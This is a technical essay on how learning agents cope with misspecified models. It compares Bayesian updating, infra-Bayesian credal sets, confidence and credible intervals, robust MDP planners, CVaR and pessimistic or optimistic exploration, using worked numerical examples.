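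The true model can also be missing from an agent's hypotheses for reasons other than size. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits (0s and 1s), and the next bit is 1 whenever the agent gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. If the agent gave this rule any positive prior probability, it would eventually predict the bits correctly. The rule ensures that it never does, so the rule can't be among its hypotheses. A competitor who can anticipate the agent's forecasts could produce such a sequence.

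*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the same difficulty in games. Two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and then at least one player faces a strategy it has ruled out. Nobody has yet found a natural, general class that includes strategies that learn to do well against all of its members.

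An agent can sometimes identify a rule that it could never run. A reader of the essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of two functions that measure a network. One returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but an agent can tell them apart with a single test on a fully connected network. A reply in the same discussion calls such cases contrived and says that no class an agent could feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for a robot in a city, but not for one in a small simulated grid.

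### What Bayes' rule guarantees

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true model some positive probability $w$. The agent's overall forecast then gives every sequence of events at least $w$ times the probability that the true model gives it. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the agent's total loss exceeds the true model's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 6.9 if $w$ is one in a thousand. Since this limit holds however long the agent runs, its errors must eventually become negligible.

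*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that, under David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem, the agent's forecasts converge to the truth for the policy it follows, but the agent may stay wrong about what would happen under other policies.

Without a grain of truth, the result depends on the sequence. The essay considers an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with a uniform prior. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin really has a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it converges to 1/2, which predicts the sequence as well as any single bias can. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. After 31 tosses, 21 of them heads, the agent gives heads a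 probability of 2/3, and the next 32 tosses are all tails.

Robert Berk described the usual outcome of misspecification in 1966. Under suitable conditions, belief concentrates on the hypothesis $q$ closest to the true distribution $p$ in relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If this is smaller by $d$ for one hypothesis than for another, the log odds in favor of the first grow by $d$ per observation on average.

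The closest hypothesis can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 1, and the odd-numbered bits behave like a coin that lands 0 nine times in ten. The agent has two hypotheses, both false.

| Hypothesis | Probability that an even bit is 1 | Probability that an odd bit is 0 | Relative entropy per pair of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

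After 100 bits, the odds in favour of the second hypothesis are typically about 1,400 to 1. The agent then gives the next even bit a probability of only 0.8 of being 1, although all fifty even bits so far have been 1s. It would refuse to pay 0.90 for a ticket that is certain to return 1. The first hypothesis was exactly right about the even bits, but the agent abandoned it because it predicted the odd bits poorly.

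### Bayesian regression with misleadingly easy data

Belief can also fail to settle on the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a Bayesian predicts a number $y$ from a number $x$ with polynomials of degree 0 to 50. The Bayesian assumes the noise in $y$ is equally large for every $x$. In fact, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. After heads, $x$ is random between −1 and 1, and $y$ is normally distributed noise around 0. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0).

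The best prediction is $y=0$ everywhere, which is one of the simplest polynomials, and half the points lie exactly on that line. Yet with 100 points, the Bayesian learner fits a curve that follows the noise and predicts badly. In similar experiments, the learner shifted its belief to increasingly complex models as data accumulated. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), which made the noise assumption correct, ordinary Bayesian learning worked very well with half the data.

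They trace the failure to averaging. A Bayesian forecast mixes many polynomials, and the mixture can give the data a higher probability than the best single polynomial does. So a Bayesian who wants to give high probability to what happens doesn't need to fix anything, but one who wants predictions close to $y$ does.

Their repair weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

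$$\text{new belief} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by checking how well different values would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Here it chose about 0.4, so 100 points counted as roughly 40, and the predictions became good again. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. In a related setting, they also tried the approach a Bayesian would naturally prefer, which is to put a prior on $\eta$ and learn it by Bayes' rule, but the data still had far too much influence.

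Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate the failure by simulation and say that further study is needed to determine whether it occurs in real data. Their example still shows that Berk's result needs conditions that a simple, standard model can violate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) draws on several other repairs. One is coarsening, in which the agent conditions on having seen data close to the observed data rather than exactly those data.

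### Starting from the wrong place

The loss from a wrong prior is easier to limit if the rest of the model is right. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, study an agent that knows how its sensors and actions work but has the wrong distribution $P'$ over its starting state instead of the true one, $P$. For a single decision that can cost at most $c$, they prove that the lowest achievable expected costs under the two distributions differ by at most

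$$c\sum_x |P(x)-P'(x)|$$

If a robot gives an obstacle a probability of 0.3 when it should be 0.2, and the highest cost is 1, the limit is 0.2. By the same reasoning, a robot that acts on the wrong prior loses at most twice that amount compared with one with the right prior. Over infinitely many steps with a discount factor of 0.9, both limits are ten times as large.

These limits do not help if the prior puts its probability on states that are only close to the true ones. In an example from Kara and Yüksel, the state is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and a sensor reports only whether it is below 0.5. The agent guesses the state, and its loss is the squared error. If its prior has 0.499 in place of 0.5, it expects the sensor to distinguish the two states perfectly and so expects zero loss. In reality the sensor always reports that the state is not below 0.5, so the agent guesses 1 every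 time and has an average loss of 1/8. The best guess, 0.75, has an average loss of 1/16.

Small displacements of this kind have only small effects if the sensor noise is smooth, as with normally distributed errors, costs are bounded and continuous, and the range of actions is limited. An engineer who knows the sensors well can therefore take reassurance from Kara and Yüksel's results, but the results don't cover an agent whose model of how the world works is wrong.

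### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis need not describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent has a prior over several such sets. The agent seeks the best result it can guarantee, as in maximin expected utility. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which every second bit is fixed and the others can be anything, including a pattern that no computer could generate.

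Suppose again that the even bits are always 1, but the odd bits now follow no law the agent can model. The hypothesis "even bits are 1" is the set of all distributions that make every even bit 1 with certainty. Before each bit, the agent can pass or bet on 0 or 1, gaining a point if it is right and losing a point if it is wrong. On an even bit, a bet on 1 gains a point under every distribution in the set. On an odd bit, each bet loses a point under some distribution in the set, so the agent passes. This strategy guarantees an average of 0.5 points per bit. If the agent also started with the hypothesis "even bits are 0", the first even bit would rule it out.

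Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't put a distribution over everything in the set. Kosoy replied that this distribution would again make definite predictions about the odd bits. She said that because an agent can compute only fairly simple distributions, Bayesians have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The two false hypotheses in the table above show how this can do harm, because a wrong guess about the odd bits made the agent lose what it knew about the even ones.

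Kosoy also told Filan that updating each distribution in a set separately isn't dynamically consistent. The agent at the two urns, for example, planned to bet but declined once it knew which urn the coin flip had determined. Kosoy and Appel restore consistency by attaching to each distribution the reward that the agent's plan would have earned if the observation had been different. They also don't rescale the probabilities after an observation.

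In the urn example, a bet wins 3 on a black marble and loses 1 on a white one. Suppose the coin picks urn X, which holds $k$ of the ten black marbles. Betting contributes $\tfrac12(0.4k-1)$ to the expected winnings, and the bet the agent would have made on urn Y contributes $\tfrac12(3-0.4k)$. These add up to 1 for every $k$. If the agent declines, only the second term remains, and it could be as low as −0.5. So the agent bets as planned, which requires it to keep track of what it would have done in situations that didn't arise.

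### How fast an agent can learn a set

An agent that starts with several sets needs to find out which hold. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this problem for repeated choices. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The average number of trips on one road is an unknown constant, and so is the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between those two destinations can change daily for any reason, including the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the two constants and leaves the split open.

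If $H(a)$ is the true set of distributions for action $a$, the regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N\max_a\min_{p\in H(a)}\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^N r_t\Big]$$

The first term is the reward that someone who knew the true set could guarantee. Matching it is a weaker standard than matching the best choice in hindsight, since an agent with no regret may still miss rewards that nobody could have guaranteed.

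Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far and acts on the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats the same action until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out more hypotheses. Its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,d^2\,m^{5/6}}{s}\sqrt N$$

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, $m$ is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome, and $R$ measures the size of the parameters. The number $s$ is small if the solutions to those equations barely touch the range of possible outcomes. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold.

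The proof needs four assumptions. Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, using linear equations. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate. The hypotheses form a space of finite dimension, and the equations depend linearly on its parameters. The first assumption excludes statements such as "this action earns at least 0.7 on average", which is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequality hypotheses often have poor regret bounds.

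Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor $d^2$ to $d$ and extend the approach to robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new result does allow inequalities.

Their learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's prices are the agent's forecast. The bettor for "even bits are 1" doesn't bet on odd bits, so it loses nothing on them. If the market gives an even bit a probability of 0.8 of being 1, this bettor's wealth grows by 22 per cent when the 1 appears. The total wealth is fixed, so this growth can't continue for long, and the price must approach 1. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits if the market's forecast of reward is too high.

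This solves the problem that the agent with two false hypotheses could not solve. It also narrows the dispute with Bayesians, since only the hypotheses are imprecise and the market's forecast for each action is a single probability distribution.

Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak do so for a special case in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, again up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve substantially lower regret. But small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. So the theory shows that agents can learn partial hypotheses from a reasonable amount of data, but not yet that they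 can usually do so in a reasonable amount of computing time.

### Bayesian replies on the same sequence

A Bayesian can answer that the agents in these examples just had poor priors. The table shows the long-run average gain per bit for several agents that bet at even odds on the sequence whose even-numbered bits are always 1, passing whenever they are indifferent.

| Agent | Odd bits all 0 | Odd bits from a fair coin | Worst possible odd bits |
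|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with one unknown bias for all bits | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bayesian with separate unknown biases for odd and even bits | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian who thinks even bits are all 1 or fair, and odd bits all 0 or fair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set-based agent with "even bits are 1" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with "odd bits are 0" as a further hypothesis | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

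The first Bayesian does very badly when the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1. Before each even bit it has seen one more 0 than 1, so it bets on 0 and loses. Its belief still converges on a bias of 1/2, the closest hypothesis it has. A wider prior with separate biases fixes this, but the agent still loses on the odd bits if those bits alternate among themselves, because it keeps finding slight tendencies that reverse.

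The third Bayesian does as well as the better of the two set-based agents. It treats the odd and even bits separately, and it uses a fair coin to represent bits that follow no law it can model. After the first 1 among the odd bits, it considers both bets worthless and stops betting on those bits. A mixture of partial predictors can therefore do everything the sets do in this game.

The stand-in stops working if a correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one still loses 1. A bet is then attractive if its probability of winning is above 0.476, and at least one of the bit's two values always has a probability of 0.5 or more. A Bayesian who thinks the bit doesn't depend on the bet will therefore always bet, whatever the prior. The set-based agent declines to bet, but the Bayesian loses every time if whoever sets the odd-numbered bits can foresee the bets.

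*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes this point with a Bayesian called Bob, who bets at the same odds on yes-or-no questions. A powerful predictor picks one of two questions, choosing one that Bob will get wrong if it can. Bob would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 per round on average. The essay calls this a Dutch book, but Bob sometimes wins, so his loss isn't guaranteed. If he gave some probability to the hypothesis that the question depends on how he will answer, he would also soon learn to stop betting. The essay considers that an odd causal structure to believe in, though it is true in this story.

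Bayesians also check their models and replace those that fail. The first Bayesian in the table could notice that the first ten even bits were all 1, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance with a fair coin, and switch to a model with separate biases. Statisticians work this way, and it is probably the most practical reply. But the switch can't be made by Bayes' rule, since the new model had no prior probability. An automated agent would need a list of patterns to test for, and that list could also omit the relevant pattern.

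### One of the sets still has to be true

Infra-Bayesianism still requires the agent's class to contain a true hypothesis, as Kosoy and Pathak say, although that hypothesis can be a partial description. If the even bits follow a rule that appears in none of the agent's sets, the regret bounds don't apply. A designer can always include the set of all distributions, which is certain to contain the true one, but the best guarantee under that set is 0 points, which the agent gets by never betting.

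The requirement is still much weaker than the Bayesian one. "Even bits are 1" can be true in a world far too complex for the agent to describe, but a complete distribution over all the bits is almost certainly wrong. Several sets can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses will do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

In agnostic learning, the agent assumes nothing about the world and tries to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that this can work when the class is small, but that in reinforcement learning it usually takes an impractical amount of data.

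Partial hypotheses can also fail by being slightly too strong. If a single even bit is 0, "even bits are 1" is false and its guarantee no longer holds. The weaker hypothesis "each even bit is 1 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before" could still be true, and it guarantees 0.49 points per bit on average. But someone has to choose the 0.99, and if the true probability is 0.98, this hypothesis is false too.

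## Where the sets come from and what caution costs

Every method that uses sets requires someone to choose how wide they are, as with the 0.99 in the weakened hypothesis about even bits. A set that is too narrow may leave out the true model, but if the set is wide enough to be safe, the agent may find no action worth taking. Engineers usually choose the width from data, using a statistical rule that limits how often the set leaves out the true model.

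### Intervals from counts

The best-known rule is Hoeffding's inequality. If an agent has tried an action $N$ times, the observed frequency of a result is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

of its true probability, except with probability at most $\gamma$. At 95 per cent confidence ($\gamma=0.05$), 100 samples give a margin of ±0.136 and 10,000 give ±0.014. So a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

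A robust planner needs all its intervals to be right at once. If each of 1,000 intervals had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 50 of them could be wrong. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, therefore divide the permitted error probability by the number of transitions. With 1,000 transitions, this widens the margin after 100 samples from ±0.136 to about ±0.23, and restoring the original margin would take about 2.9 times as many samples. With a million transitions, the margin after 100 samples would still be only about ±0.30.

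Hoeffding's margin is the same for every observed frequency, so it is wider than necessary for probabilities near 0 or 1. After 95 successes in 100 trials, it gives a range of 0.81 to 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.887 to 0.984. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals throughout because they are usually tighter.

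Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. This succeeds with probability 1 if heads has any chance and with probability 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is the case. Planners with open-ended goals like this one have to assume they know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for any possible transition.

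Kueffner and colleagues also found a mistake in how many planners use confidence intervals. These planners collect data, compute intervals, and collect more data if the result is not precise enough. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but a planner that keeps checking has many chances to be wrong. With the usual intervals at a sufficiently strict confidence level, there is at least one value of the true probability that some interval in an endless series is certain to miss. This mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of several published methods, though Kueffner and colleagues couldn't make programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because its intervals are so wide.

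They replace these intervals with confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. On standard test problems, their program needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the earlier state of the art. Much of the earlier caution therefore came from inefficient statistics and added no safety.

### Credible regions and expert judgement

A Bayesian can take the set from the posterior distribution. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses credible intervals, which contain the unknown value with a stated posterior probability. With a uniform prior, 95 successes in 100 trials give a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.888 to 0.978, almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

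The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated data sets, whatever that value is, while a credible interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing it if the prior and the model are right. Suppose an agent starts with a $\text{Beta}(100,100)$ belief about an arm whose true success rate is 0.9. After nine successes in ten pulls, its credible interval is 0.45 to 0.59, which misses the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.55 to 1.00, which contains it.

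Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argued that confidence regions make robust planners too conservative, and used Bayesian inference to choose the size and position of smaller sets. Ordinary credible regions can also be larger than necessary, because a region that covers 95 per cent of the belief about a whole distribution has to allow for errors in every direction, while a planner only needs a bound on the expected value of the next state. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, with plenty of data, the credible region is wider than necessary in some directions by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. At 95 per cent, its formula gives a factor of 2.5 for 10 states and 6.8 for 101. Building a region separately for each state and action also means that the permitted error must again be divided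 among them. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) says this makes the method impractical for large models.

Guarantees that assume very little can require enormous amounts of data. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compares a credible radius for investment portfolios with one that requires no assumption about the form of the distribution. Halving the credible radius takes four times as much data, while halving the other takes about 34 million times as much in 25 dimensions.

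An expert's interval has no known error rate unless someone has checked how often that expert's earlier intervals were right. Experts may be more useful for describing how a model's probabilities are related. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. Engineers know how the chance of successful communication depends on the rover's position and the channels' reliabilities, but they don't know the reliabilities themselves. Data from every position then help to estimate the same two reliabilities. The method can sometimes detect a wrong formula, because if no pair of reliabilities fits all the intervals, that is evidence against the engineers' formula.

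### Linearly updated intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, let engineers combine a starting interval with data. The interval, from $\underline p$ to $\overline p$, has a strength of $n$ imaginary earlier trials. After $k$ successes in $N$ real trials it becomes

$$\frac{n\underline p+k}{n+N}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{n\overline p+k}{n+N}$$

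If the starting interval is 0 to 1, this is the same as Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model for two outcomes. Suilen and colleagues add a second, lower strength for data that contradict the interval. Suppose an engineer expects a gripper to succeed with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and sets the strengths to 10 and 5, but the gripper succeeds in only 8 of 20 trials. Because this result contradicts the interval, the planner uses the lower strength, and the interval moves to 0.48 to 0.50. The higher strength would have moved it only to 0.53 to 0.57.

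Both of those intervals lie above the observed frequency of 0.40, so they are not confidence intervals. Their width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, faster than chance errors, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With a starting interval of 0 to 1, a strength of 10 and a true probability of one half, the interval contains the truth about 73 per cent of the time after 100 trials but only 9 per cent of the time after 10,000. After 10,000 trials, the interval usually misses the true probability by less than 0.01, which may not affect the policy. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) states that the method doesn't guarantee a set containing the true model, but reports that its results in tests were tighter and still sound.

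### Agents on the same tasks

The choice between the safe route, worth 0.85, and the shortcut, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, shows what an agent can lose by being cautious. Three agents each see ten trial runs of the shortcut. The first trusts the observed frequency and takes the shortcut after nine or more successes. The second, a Bayesian with a uniform prior, takes it only after ten. The third uses the lower end of a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval and never takes it, because even ten successes out of ten give a lower limit of only 0.69.

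| Agent | Shortcut works 80% of the time | Shortcut works 95% of the time | Average over all success rates | Worst success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.831 | 0.941 | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| Bayesian | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Robust | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

The robust agent has the best worst case and the lowest average. It would take the shortcut only after 23 successes in a row. The Bayesian agent has the highest average, which is guaranteed because the average uses its own prior. Its worst case is close to the robust agent's.

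Suilen and colleagues compared four learners on six simulated tasks, including aircraft collision avoidance and a slippery grid with traps, and repeated each experiment 100 times. One learner used linearly updated intervals, one used Hoeffding intervals, one used point estimates, and one used sets from UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner with linearly updated intervals was the first to find an optimal policy on every task, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on some.

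In one game, the agent starts with 10 coins and has six chances to bet at even odds, each with a 20 per cent chance of winning. It should never bet. The three learners with intervals got this right from the start, but the one with point estimates needed almost 10,000 games to recover from bad estimates. Its initial estimate was one half, so a single early win was enough to make a bet look profitable. It also tended to predict better results than its policy achieved, while the other three usually predicted worse ones.

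Another task was a chain of 30 states in which a failed move sends the agent back to the start. All three interval learners chose wrong actions at some point. Two of them recovered within about 100 runs, but the UCRL2 learner took more than 100,000. Suilen and colleagues attribute its slowness to broader exploration, but the width of its intervals must also have mattered. By the formula they give, the interval for an action in this task includes every probability from 0 to 1 until the action has been tried more than 6,000 times.

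These results favour intervals over careless point estimates, but none of the learners planned with a full distribution over models. The Hoeffding results are also hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the margin, rather than the permitted error, by the number of transitions. This makes the intervals narrower when they should be wider.

Suilen and colleagues also tested what happens when the environment changes. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the chain's probabilities so that the best action became the worst. They capped the weight of the old data to help the learner adapt. For example, an action might succeed in 95 per cent of 10,000 trials and then in only 5 of the next 100. Its estimated success rate would still be 0.94 without a cap, but 0.50 with the old data capped at 100 trials. Only the learner with linearly updated intervals found the best policy both before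 and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out Hoeffding intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes fixed probabilities. A Bayesian agent could instead include the possibility of a sudden change in its model, but the test included no such agent.

In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) do include a distribution over models in their comparison. In a spread betting task, their risk-averse Bayesian planner was more robust and had less variable results than either a standard risk-averse planner or one that used a worst-case set. They were testing their own method, but its advantage was greatest when there were few past records of market movements, which is when critics of Bayesian planning expect it to do badly.

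Schnitzer and colleagues measured how much a robust guarantee can understate the value of a good policy. They drew 100,000 runs from each simulated task, built sets with 99.9 per cent confidence, and calculated the lowest value those sets allowed for the true best policy. The actual values in the table are approximate.

| Task | Actual expected value | Guarantee from separate intervals | Guarantee from shared parameters |
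|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance, smallest version | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Betting game, smallest version | 27 | 14.4 | 25.8 |
| Betting game, largest version | 62 | 17.5 | 56.5 |
| Mars rover, smallest version | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |

With a separate interval for each probability, the rover's engineers could guarantee nothing about a policy that succeeds about half the time. When the planner used the known relations between the probabilities, the guarantee came close to the actual value, with the same data and confidence level. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also reduces the data needed for a robust guarantee by using knowledge of how a model divides into parts. The objection that safe sets make an agent useless is therefore correct for some sets, but the cause may be discarded knowledge rather than caution.

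### Between the average and the worst case

Ma and colleagues see "a large middle ground" between trusting one model and preparing for the worst. Suppose a robot is choosing among three routes, and its posterior gives equal probability to ten models. In eight of the models, the shortcut is worth 1, and in the other two it is worth 0.4 and 0. The main road is worth 0.8 in nine models and 0.3 in the other, and a detour is worth 0.5 in all ten.

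| Route | Average | Value reached in nine models out of ten | Average of the worst two models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Main road | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The percentile criterion maximises the result that a policy achieves in a stated share of plausible models, here nine tenths. It favours the main road, but it does not account for how bad the results are in the remaining tenth. The main road would still score 0.80 if its worst value fell from 0.3 to 0.

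Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes that into account by averaging the worst share of cases. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* because it reflects both the probability and the size of bad outcomes. Averaged over the worst fifth of models, CVaR also favours the main road. If the main road's worst value fell to 0, its CVaR would be 0.40 and the criterion would favour the detour.

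CVaR starts from a single distribution, which suggests that it belongs to the Bayesian camp. But if $p(M)$ is the posterior probability of model $M$, $V(M)$ is the policy's value in that model, and $\alpha$ is the share of worst cases, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_q\sum_M q(M)\,V(M),\qquad q(M)\le\frac{p(M)}{\alpha}$$

where $q$ ranges over probability distributions. With $\alpha=0.2$, no model can have a probability above 0.5, so the worst case for the main road is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.8=0.55$. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore has a Bayesian's beliefs but chooses like a maximin agent with a credal set around those beliefs. If $\alpha=1$, it maximises the average. If $\alpha$ is close to 0, it considers only the worst model. The percentile criterion also combines a Bayesian posterior with a rule other than expected utility.

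Neither the data nor the posterior determines $\alpha$. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a risk-averse Bayesian tends to underestimate a policy's true value, and that this underestimation grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulates. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters most at the beginning, when the agent has the least data.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, considers an aggressive medical treatment that helps most patients but harms a few, and suggests letting each patient decide how much risk to take. For a delivery robot, its designers or a regulator would have to decide. Maximising expected utility, as a Bayesian does, also requires a choice, since someone has to decide how bad a crash is compared with a late delivery. People can at least discuss those consequences, but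 few could say why they prefer planning for the worst tenth of models to planning for the worst fifth.

### Pessimism with fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed log can't test an action that looks good. Suppose a log contains five tries of each of 20 actions that work half the time, and 100 tries of another action, 80 of which succeeded. There is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded every time. If one did, a planner that ranks actions by observed success rate will prefer it to the action with 100 tries. This mistake becomes more likely as the number of rarely tried actions grows.

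A pessimistic planner compares the lower ends of the intervals. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts these at 0.39 for five successes out of five and 0.66 for 80 out of 100, so the planner picks the well-tested action. A Bayesian planner with a separate uniform prior for each action estimates 0.86 and 0.79, so it makes the same mistake as the first planner. A hierarchical prior would help by letting it use the results of the other poorly tested actions, which suggest that five straight successes were probably luck. Pessimism gives similar protection without requiring the designer to specify how the actions are related, but it may reject a better action.

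The problem is worse when an agent learns a model from the log and plans with it, because planning favors policies that exploit the model's errors. Rigter's RAMBO algorithm counters this by training the model adversarially, so that it predicts poor results for actions unlike those in the data. Rigter's other method uses risk-averse planning for the same purpose. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also learns from a fixed batch of data and applies a risk measure to the posterior, so the robust and Bayesian remedies are similar.

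### Optimism while exploring

An agent that can collect more data should often judge each action by its best plausible result instead of its worst. The robust planner at the gambling machine never tried the unknown arm, which pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. An optimistic planner rates that arm at 0.7, above the known arm's 0.55, and tries it. If the arm is good, the agent gains. If it is bad, the upper limit soon falls below 0.55 and the agent returns to the known arm.

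Suilen and colleagues use the same set both to explore and to choose the final policy. Their agent explores with the policy that is best under the most favourable model in the set, then delivers the policy with the best worst case. Schnitzer and colleagues do the same, and update the exploring policy whenever the number of times some action has been tried in some state doubles. With shared parameters, their learner needed up to ten times fewer runs to reach a given guarantee than with separate intervals. The sets were narrower, so the agent wasted less time on possibilities that the data had already made implausible.

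Optimism is suitable only when failures during learning do little harm. Kueffner and colleagues let their agent enter unsafe states and then return it to the start, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. A robot that learns while it works must weigh what it could learn against the damage it might do. The Bayes-adaptive planner makes that comparison directly, if its prior is reasonable and the problem is small enough to solve. With intervals, engineers must decide when the agent should switch from the upper limits to the lower ones.
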